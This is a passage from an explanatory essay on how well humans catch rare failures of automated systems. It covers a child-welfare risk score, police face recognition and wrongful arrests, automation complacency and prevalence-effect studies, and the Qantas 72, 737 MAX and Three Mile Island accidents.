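The study has three important limits. First, most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Second, the "right" scores were the model's own estimates from corrected data, so we can't use the study to find cases where the model worked properly but was wrong about an unusual family. Third, the researchers recalculated the scores later, when staff might already have changed the record, for example by naming a different adult as the suspected abuser. If investigations tended to add facts that raised the recalculated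 score, some screeners would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these changes affected the scores less than the database fault did.

### What the screeners had besides the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the catches mainly to the information available to the screeners, who had the allegation itself and could look up the family's records directly. The fault lay between the database and the model, so the records still showed the history that had reached the model as false zeros.

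The fault therefore had little to do with how hard a case was for a person to judge. In the joint-failure formula, the covariance between the tool's errors and the screeners' errors was probably small. It may even have been negative, because the families most affected by the fault had long histories for screeners to find.

Still, neither the records nor the call was easy to use. The county had bought the tool because the records contain hundreds of items per case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), which also discusses the hotline, notes that a call often contains too little information to establish whether a child is at risk.

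The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a family from the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, and whether it helped that the tool displayed only a number. A list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have led screeners to think they didn't need to check the records. The study looked back at past decisions, so it couldn't test any of these explanations.

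Later research at the same office gives mixed evidence about the screeners' overrides. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20% if the score alone had decided, compared with 9% under the screeners' decisions. The smaller gap doesn't show that the overrides were accurate, because screeners could also narrow it by overruling correct scores. In another study, described in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), screeners received little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable, and made a collaborative game of learning how it behaved. Such distrust would help them catch errors, but it would also lead them to override correct scores.

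### How a search picks the wrong face

Police use face recognition to identify the person in a picture, often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a set of numbers, compares it with every face in a database, and gives each comparison a similarity score. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that in police investigations the software can hand the closest faces to a human reviewer without requiring a minimum similarity score. Such a search returns candidates even when the culprit is not in the database, in which case all of them are innocent.

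A threshold reduces the problem, but it doesn't remove it in a large database. Suppose each comparison with a stranger has a chance f of scoring above the threshold, and the database holds N strangers. Then

P(at least one false match) = 1 − (1 − f)^N

British police search about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. If f is one in 100 million, a search for someone who is not in the database has a 17% chance of producing a false match. If f is ten times higher, the chance is 85%. (NIST cautions that some programs don't work as a series of separate comparisons, and the formula doesn't apply to those.)

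The top false match is also the person, out of millions, whose face the software rated most similar to the suspect's. An officer who checks the match by comparing the two faces is using much the same evidence, so a face that the software wrongly matches has a good chance of fooling the officer too. The database fault at the hotline produced wrong scores regardless of how hard they would be for a screener to catch, whereas a face search selects the people an officer will find hardest to rule out.

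### Which groups get more false matches

False matches are much more common for some groups than for others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that this happens even with excellent photographs. One possible cause is that the training images include too few faces from those groups, which would make these people rare inputs.

The size of the gap depends on the program. NIST's slides, last updated in December 2025, show false-alarm rates about 200 times higher for East Asian women and about 19 times higher for West African women than for East European women. They also mark results where the difference is no more than threefold. The gap for East Asian women is partly due to the test database, which held more than three times as many of them as East European women and so gave the software more chances to confuse them. But the database held fewer than half as many West African women as East European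 women, so if most false matches are between women from the same region, their gap is about fiftyfold per comparison.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes an independent test of the program that British police use to search their national database. At the setting police use, the program found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. For searches where the person was not in the database, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives false-match rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, these false-match rates are for a lower setting of the program. At that setting, about 50 of 500 searches for Black women who are not in the database would produce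 a false match, while 500 such searches for white people would most likely produce none.

A stricter setting would lower those rates but also give police fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to keep a biased version after complaining that a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought a program that it says can run without significant differences between groups. Better software should produce fewer false matches, but those that remain will probably be closer lookalikes and so harder for an officer to reject.

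### How well people compare faces

The Home Office relies on people to stop false matches. A trained operator compares the photographs and passes a confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it and is supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

Experiments suggest that people do the visual part of this check poorly. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of candidates from a system that screens passport applications for fraud and asked whether the person in a new photograph was among them. Participants were wrong on more than half of the trials with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, so daily practice apparently did not help. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate than either group, so training and selection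 can help.

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) found a similar advantage for examiners in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. On difficult pairs of photographs, facial examiners had a median AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.68 for students. Combining one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements, which suggests that experts and programs make partly different errors. But the examiners had months to finish the test, and a detective who glances at two photographs would probably perform more like the students.

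People judge faces less independently when they know the software has found a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw an earlier decision about whether the faces matched. Seeing it did not change how well they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, but it shifted their ratings a full step on the scale towards that decision. A "match" label therefore made them more willing to accept any pair, whether or not the faces matched.

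People may also be least accurate on the same groups as the software. Meissner and Brigham (2001) reviewed decades of experiments on memory for faces and found that people were about one and a half times as likely to falsely recognise a stranger of another race as a stranger of their own. Comparing two photographs is a different task from remembering a face, but the finding is still a reason to expect that people and software will both be wrong more often about minorities.

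### The arrests

In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler list 14 Americans whom police wrongly arrested after a false face match. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against police use of face recognition and represents some of the people on the list.

Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after police missed a wrong face match. She lived in Oklahoma when someone defrauded several banks in Maryland. A bank investigator sent a picture of the culprit to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photograph. Detectives compared the pictures, thought the two women looked alike, and got warrants. They did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma, or look into a name on one of the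 fraudulent cheques.

In other cases, the police had a clear reason for doubt or could easily have found one. The details about Robert Dillon come partly from the ACLU of Florida, which is suing on his behalf.

| Person arrested | Where and when | Evidence against the match |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | Police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else |
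| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | Tattoos covered his arms, unlike the suspect's |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect was not visibly so |
| Robert Dillon | Florida, 2024 | He lived over 300 miles away, and a number-plate search found no trace of his car near the scene |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |

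The software's output in Dillon's case was also easy to misread. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the search gave him a similarity score of 93%. NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities of a match, although 93% sounds like the chance that he was guilty.

A *Washington Post* investigation found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people based solely on a face match, according to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025). In most of these arrests, police had not made basic checks, such as asking for an alibi. In Britain, the police inspectorate found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful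 Arrests* (2026). Inspectors said that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases.

Written rules have not been enough to prevent wrongful arrests. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a suspect cheque in 2024, although the department's own policy, according to his lawsuit, treated face matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the suit go ahead in November 2026 and ruled that an uncorroborated match cannot justify an arrest. Osorio is not on the ACLU's list, so the true number of such arrests is higher than 14.

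### The matches that officers reject

Nobody can work out a catch rate from these cases. British police run about 25,000 searches a month on the national database, and officers presumably reject many wrong candidates. Those rejections have no consequences for the innocent person, and the public rarely hears of them. The hotline study covers both good and bad decisions, while the evidence about police is almost all failures. Police may therefore catch most false matches, and the screeners also missed many wrong scores.

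The count of failures is also incomplete, because defendants who don't know about a face recognition search can't argue that it matched the wrong person. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that the *Washington Post* obtained rarely seen records of more than 1,000 investigations and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software.

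A British government log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, shows that better records are possible. It covers cameras that check passing faces against a watchlist, and it has separate columns for incorrect alerts and for incorrect alerts on which officers acted. The difference is the number of incorrect alerts that officers caught. The entries for the port of Holyhead show no alerts, which is less surprising given that the watchlists there held only a few thousand faces. Such a log is needed more for police searches after a crime, where the database is thousands of times larger.

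### Evidence from outside the system

The biggest difference seems to be that screeners had evidence that had not passed through the automated system. They learned about a family from a caller and from records that the fault did not affect. Detectives often had only the match and confirmations that depended on it.

A witness who picks a suspect from a line-up can seem to confirm a face match independently when the two are not independent. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit's photograph 70% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect's 10% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by seven (0.7 / 0.1). But if a face search chose the suspect, even an innocent one will look a lot like the culprit. The witness might pick that person 60% of the time, especially if the other photographs look less like the culprit, and being picked then multiplies the odds by only about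 1.2 (0.7 / 0.6). Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed line-ups of this kind, and a restaurant employee picked out Dillon in one.

People who pass on a match can also leave out that it came from software. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition software had identified Williams. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case, so they had no way to know that this was the same software match.

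Outside evidence is not enough, however. The police in Dillon's case had already searched for his car, but the ACLU of Florida says they left the result out of their warrant application. Screeners hear about the allegation as part of their ordinary work, whereas a detective usually has to look for an alibi, and does so after seeing a face that seems to fit. The incentives also differ, because rejecting a report is routine for screeners, who turn away more than half of those they decide on, while a detective who rejects a match may have no suspect left.

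Under a settlement with Robert Williams, another man on the list, Detroit's police can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a line-up. Indiana has a similar law. Osorio supplied the outside evidence in his own case by showing that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque, but by then he had already been in jail.

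## How often do operators notice a rare automation failure?

Police seldom record the face matches they reject, but psychologists who study pilots and plant operators can measure directly how often people notice a failure. They make the automation in a simulator fail at a chosen moment and record who notices.

This research usually starts with *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial control rooms with some examples from aircraft.

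### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice that both tasks need.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. The expert also has to take over when something is already wrong, so they can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

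Operators also tend to forget knowledge they rarely use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. De-Arteaga and colleagues had the same concern about later hires at the Allegheny hotline.

An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't have that time.

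Bainbridge concluded from experiments on vigilance that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

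Even an alert operator has trouble judging the machine's decisions. The plant uses a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so nobody can check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how reliable the operator's judgement is. Meehl raised a similar challenge to clinicians who overrule a formula.

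Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, since their operators get the least practice.

This is mostly an argument, supported by scattered studies, and the claim that skills fade applies unevenly to medicine and law. For example, radiologists get plenty of practice if they still read every scan, but not if they see only the scans that a classifier passes on.

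Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, accept Bainbridge's ironies but object to the field's habit of treating variation in how people work as a defect. They think systems function only because people keep adapting to conditions that the designers did not foresee. In one study they cite, anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitor before every heart operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. A detection rate from a simulator leaves out adjustments like this, because they prevent failures before anyone can count them. But Hollnagel and Dekker do not count how often people's improvisations make things worse, which is also needed to judge their overall effect.

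### Failures during a simulated flight

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the classic experiment on complacency in 1993. Twenty-four people did three jobs at once on a computer: they kept a moving target centred, managed fuel, and backed up an automated system that was supposed to detect and fix engine faults. In some groups the automation caught the same share of faults throughout, either about seven in eight or a little over half. In the others it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

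People noticed about 33% of the faults their automation missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when its reliability varied. This difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. Another 16 people, who had only the engine display to watch, noticed nearly all the missed faults whether or not the reliability varied.

So people were able to see the faults. They seem to have missed them because they were busy with the other two jobs and the automation's steady performance gave them no reason to check it again. Giving less attention to a reliable machine is not always a mistake, since the fuel and the moving target needed attention too. It becomes complacency when someone checks less often than the machine's record justifies, and a system that misses one fault in eight should be checked often.

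Even the better automation in that experiment failed every few minutes. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a rarer failure, one that occurred only once in a half-hour session. People noticed it less often when they had other tasks to do, and in that condition they were more likely to miss a failure near the end of the session than one near the beginning. That fits Bainbridge's argument, although one failure in half an hour is still far more frequent than one in a career.

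Other studies tested how people respond when automation gives wrong advice or fails to report a problem. People make *omission errors* when they miss a problem because the automation did not announce it, and *commission errors* when they follow a wrong instruction. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simplified flight task with gauges that were always right. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the critical events. Students with an aid responded to only 59% of the events that it failed to announce, and they followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted them. Mosier and colleagues (1998) had found both kinds of error among airline pilots. The pilots missed about half of the events that the automation did not report. When it falsely reported an engine fire, they generally shut the engine down, even though they said in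 a questionnaire that they would want more evidence than a single message.

Students who had no aid did best because they had to look at the gauges. Hospital experiments have had similar results. In one, readers using a mammography tool found fewer of the cancers it had missed than they had found without the tool.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. They also concluded that automation bias affects experts and beginners, whether they work alone or in teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. A warning about a particular case may still reduce the bias, since the physicians who saw a traffic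 light beside each piece of AI advice did somewhat better.

### Rare targets

Research on *visual search* suggests that people would miss rare failures even if they looked at every case. In these experiments, people look at a series of images and say whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that in a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the *prevalence effect*.

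People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a luggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players' detection rate was 92% for items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 items that turned up less than 0.15% of the time, though some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, notes that cancer appears in up to about 1% of screening mammograms, but any particular sign of it can be ten times rarer. Similarly, a doctor using a classifier that fails in several ways might stay alert to its common mistakes and still miss the one it makes only on infants.

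Signal detection theory offers two explanations for the extra misses. People might become worse at telling targets from clutter, which would lower d′, or they might demand more evidence before saying yes, which would leave d′ unchanged. For example, someone with a d′ of 2 might find 84% of targets and raise a false alarm on 16% of the other images. If they raise their threshold by one standard deviation, they will find only 50% of targets, but false alarms will fall to about 2%.

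The higher threshold may be a sensible trade. In 1,000 images with ten targets, it misses three or four more targets but avoids about 135 false alarms. It does harm overall only if missing a target is more than about 40 times as bad as a false alarm, which could well be true when the target is a treatable cancer. People make the same trade when they become reluctant to overrule a system that is seldom wrong.

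The evidence favours the second explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. d′ did not change consistently, and novices did not differ reliably from professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, but the average is probably too high, since smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data.

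Some misses in simple laboratory tasks are slips, in which people press "no" out of habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe showed in 2009 that slips can't explain all the misses, because people often miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct their last answer.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose another cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After one in four displays, the researchers asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for this, the rarity of the target added little to their predictions of accuracy.

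I doubt that mind wandering explains most of the prevalence effect in general. In this experiment, it went with more false alarms as well as more misses, which indicates a lower d′, but the pooled studies found no consistent drop in d′. People may also have been more willing to admit to mind wandering after an answer they felt unsure of. Dewis and colleagues cautiously suggest that rarity has some direct effect and also makes minds wander. If they are partly right, rare failures reduce operators' attention as well as their willingness to report them.

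### The same cancers at work and in the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the prevalence effect on radiologists at work. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer, to the normal screening work of an American hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. One of 14 radiologists read each added mammogram, and none reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours.

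The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session where half the cases were cancer. In the session, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed. The false alarm rate was 20% at work and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher at work, where the patients seemed real. But a false alarm in the laboratory session could not frighten a patient, so radiologists could also flag doubtful cases more freely there. The published d′ was about 1.4 at work and 1.8 in the session, which hints that radiologists also distinguished cancers from normal cases better when they had no other work to do, although 50 cancers are too few to be sure. A cleaner test is hardly possible, because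 radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

The Swedish study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 old screening mammograms, half from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, read the mammograms without knowing the proportion of cancers. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI system.

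| | Cancers recalled (of 379) | Healthy women recalled (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 (61%) | 6 (2%) |
| Half of cases cancer, no AI | 307 (81%) | 124 (33%) |
| Half of cases cancer, with AI | 284 (75%) | 53 (14%) |

The radiologists were more willing to recall women than the original readers had been, and they recalled far more women both with and without cancer. They were no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Their d′, which measures that ability, works out to about 1.3, against 2.4 for the original screening, probably because the original readers could also see patients' histories and the study's readers could not.

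The researchers had set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and using it moved the radiologists part of the way back towards the original pattern. With AI they missed 39 cancers that they had recalled without it, and caught 16 that they had missed. Average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13. The radiologists always read without AI first, so practice may explain some of the change, and three readers are too few to represent the profession. Still, the result suggests that a classifier set for common cases can lead people to apply the same caution to an unusual group.

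In most experiments where clinicians receive wrong advice, disease is also far more common than in their normal work. The clinicians were probably readier to raise an alarm than they would be at work, so the rates at which they caught disease the system had missed are likely too high.

### Feedback in control rooms, courts and clinics

Much of this research assumes a person watching a continuous process, but a judge or doctor handles separate cases, which changes what they can miss.

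An operator can fail to look at all, as people in the 1993 experiment apparently did. This kind of complacency is less of a danger for a judge, who has to rule on each defendant, or a radiologist, who has to open each scan, than for a doctor who waits for software to raise an alert. The prevalence effect applies more readily to judges and radiologists than complacency does, because it appears even when people must dismiss each image before the next one comes up.

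The biggest difference is in what people find out afterwards.

| Setting | How people learn of a missed failure | What they seldom learn |
|---|---|---|
| Control room or cockpit | Readings drift or an alarm sounds, often within minutes | That the automation is compensating for a fault |
| Breast screening | The cancer turns up months or years later | That a patient they cleared had cancer, if another clinic finds it |
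| Bail court | A released defendant misses court or is arrested | That a jailed defendant would have come to court |
| Child-welfare hotline | Someone calls about the child again | What happened in families that nobody visited |

An operator who misses a failure usually finds out, sometimes too late, and can learn what the early signs looked like. Doctors and judges have fewer chances to learn this way. In experiments by Vinas and colleagues, most physicians did not realize that the AI's labels were meaningless, even though they saw every patient's result immediately.

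More feedback may not always help people catch rare failures. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after each image whether they were right increased the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when they are rare. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues also describe several studies in which the effect disappeared without feedback. Song and Wolfe found the effect for road hazards only when drivers in a simulated task got feedback, and Papesh, Heisick and Warner found the same for people comparing unfamiliar faces. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe saw no significant shift without feedback in either experts or novices looking for cancerous blood cells. But the effect can occur without feedback, because Dewis and colleagues gave none and their participants still missed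 more of the rare targets.

Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate how many rare failures a doctor or judge would miss. People who get no feedback can make the opposite error. Levari and colleagues showed in 2018 that when a category becomes rare, such people start to include milder examples in it. A judge who meets fewer dangerous defendants might begin to see danger in ordinary ones, and more often overrule correct recommendations to release them. These studies didn't test judges, so this is only a plausible guess.

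In real jobs, operators also hear more about one kind of error than the other. A radiologist soon learns that most of the women recalled for tests were healthy, but learns about missed cancers late or never, which should encourage fewer recalls. A bail judge hears only about mistaken releases, which should encourage more detention. The weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did become stricter after a violent case. In both jobs, experience can make people more confident without making them better at spotting the system's errors.

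A doctor can often order another test before deciding, and a judge can ask another question, whereas the operators Bainbridge wrote about had to work out what was wrong while the plant or aircraft kept running. But hospitals and courts don't always allow time for this. The bail hearings in Angelova and colleagues' study, for example, were very short.

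## What do aviation and nuclear accidents show about operator override?

Aircraft and nuclear plants record what the machinery did and how the operators responded, so accident investigators can often reconstruct an override second by second. They can then see whether the operators failed to notice the problem, knew no better than the automated system, lacked the authority or time to act, or chose the wrong alternative.

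### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. Almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. Nobody died, but *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), reports that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The trouble came from data on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Three units supplied this figure, and the flight computers normally averaged the first two. If one of those two strayed far from the others, the computers instead used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single spike, but unit 1 was sending many false spikes, and two that came 1.2 seconds apart could get through. One recorded spike was 50.6 degrees,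 when the normal angle in cruise is 2 or 3. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down.

This was a failure on a rare input in the strict sense. It is the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, and the manufacturer had not found the problem in its reviews, simulations or safety assessment. The failure was rare enough to meet the certification requirements for an event of that severity.

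In the two minutes before the first dive, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots heard at least 22 caution chimes, ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings. The captain saw that his airspeed and altitude readings were fluctuating while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he flew by the steady ones. But no message indicated a problem with the flight controls, and the aircraft, like most airliners, did not show its pilots the angle of attack.

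When the nose dropped, the captain pulled back on his control stick within about a second, but for roughly two seconds it had no effect. The stick on an A330 has no mechanical link to the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. It sends a signal to the flight computers, which move them. The captain had noticed the error and responded correctly, but he had no authority over the aircraft until the controls began to work again. He then recovered, after losing 690 feet. A milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and the stick again had no effect for about two seconds.

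The pilots could probably have prevented the second dive, and perhaps the first, by pressing a button that switched off the air data from the faulty unit. The instructions on their screen were to change the source of some of the captain's readings and to restart one of the flight computers, and neither action stopped the bad data. According to the ATSB's timeline, the instruction to press the button did not appear until half an hour after the first dive, among so many other messages that the crew had stopped relying on the screen.

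So they chose a plan that did not depend on a diagnosis. They told everyone to stay strapped in, headed for the nearest suitable airport, at Learmonth in Western Australia, and flew there by hand without the autopilot or the automatic throttle. They landed about 50 minutes after the first dive. The ATSB called their response "timely and appropriate". It worked because the aircraft still flew almost normally by hand. (After the second dive the controls had also dropped into a backup mode without the usual stall protection, which probably ruled out a third, but the pilots could not count on that.)

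Eight days after the accident, Airbus told pilots to switch off the faulty unit if the same fault appeared. Airbus had to revise this procedure twice in the next three months (ATSB, 2011). The first revision covered the possibility that the buttons' "off" lights would fail to come on. The second, issued after another Qantas A330 developed the fault in December, was meant to make sure that the bad data stopped reaching other systems. Airbus then redesigned the software so that one unit's errors could no longer cause a dive.

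### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the 737 MAX crashes, software also pushed the nose down because of a false angle-of-attack reading, but there the manufacturer had counted on pilots to stop it. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) tilted the horizontal tail to lower the nose when either of two sensors showed too high an angle. Pilots could interrupt or reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, pilots had to flip two cutout switches, which also disconnected the electric motor they would normally use to move the tail back.

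Three crews are known to have encountered this fault in flight. The table is based on the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

| Flight | Gap between the two sensors | What the pilots did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | About 20° | Flipped the cutout switches, tried turning the system back on, then cut it out again and trimmed by hand | Landed |
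| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 automatic commands with the wheel switches, the last few only partly | All 189 on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59° | Flipped the cutout switches, then apparently turned the system back on about half a minute before impact | All 157 on board died |

The crew of Lion Air 610 noticed that the nose was being pushed down, since they countered it repeatedly for six minutes, but they do not seem to have recognised this as a fault with a known remedy. The Ethiopian crew found the remedy, but by then the tail was set to push the nose down, and cutting out the system left it there. They had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Their attempt to restore the electric motor seems to have let MCAS act again.

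The first crew's success protected only their own flight. Afterwards the captain told an engineer about three of the warnings, but the fault was still there when the next crew took off.

### The override in Boeing's safety assessment

Before an aircraft enters service, its manufacturer rates how serious each possible failure would be, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it at once with the ordinary controls and no exceptional skill, and then follow a memorised procedure. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed manufacturers to assume this.

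A small change in such an assumption can make a large difference to the risk. Suppose a fault appears once in a million flights. If pilots stop it 999 times out of 1,000, it will cause one crash in a billion flights. If they stop it two times out of three, it will cause one in three million. (Three flights are far too few to estimate the real rate for MCAS.)

Boeing had tested pilots on an MCAS failure in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the stabilizer on the tail. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose go down. In flight, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain who landed safely had worked through checklists for unreliable airspeed, the altitude disagreement and, third, a runaway stabilizer,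 which was the only one that dealt with MCAS.

The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and that the assessment had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots. Flight recorder data support the first finding well. The second is plausible but harder to prove, because the NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and did not compare pilots who had the extra alarms with pilots who didn't. It also acknowledged that design, training and experience affect how people respond. It did cite a similar accident, the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. French investigators concluded that a succession of failure messages had kept that crew from working out what was wrong.

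Better instructions did not prevent the second crash. Nine days after the first, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the stabilizer trim switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crash came four months later.

### Three Mile Island

The pilots in both aircraft cases were right to resist the automation, which was wrong, but the automation at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was right during the accident on 28 March 1979.

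The accident began when pumps that helped carry heat away from the reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve opened to let off pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. This was dangerous because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. About two minutes in, the falling pressure triggered emergency pumps, which started forcing water back in. A few minutes later, the operators stopped one pump and cut most of the flow from the other. Roughly half of the core eventually melted, although little radiation escaped.

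Two displays had misled the operators. A panel light went out when the control system signalled the relief valve to close, and they took this to mean that the valve had closed. The plant also had no gauge for the water in the reactor, so operators judged it by the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank with the stuck valve at its top. Steam escaping through the valve let water rise into the tank, so the gauge read high while the reactor was running dry. Their training had stressed never letting this tank fill up. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and turned down the supply.

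This was a false override, and it failed at the second step because the operators did not know better than the automatic system. They knew something was wrong, since more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and they had full authority over the pumps. But they trusted the water level, which was a poor sign of a leak in this case, while the automatic system responded correctly to the pressure. They could see the pressure falling as the level rose, which should have made them suspicious. The pipe below the relief valve was also hot, but they were used to that because the valve had leaked for some time before the accident. More than two hours passed before anyone shut a backup valve and stopped the leak. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

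Operators at a similar plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had made the same mistake 18 months earlier. A relief valve stuck open there too, and they cut back the emergency cooling because of a high water level. The reactor was running at only 9% power and they closed off the leak in about 20 minutes, so the incident did no damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned in a memo that the same sequence at full power could well damage the fuel, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

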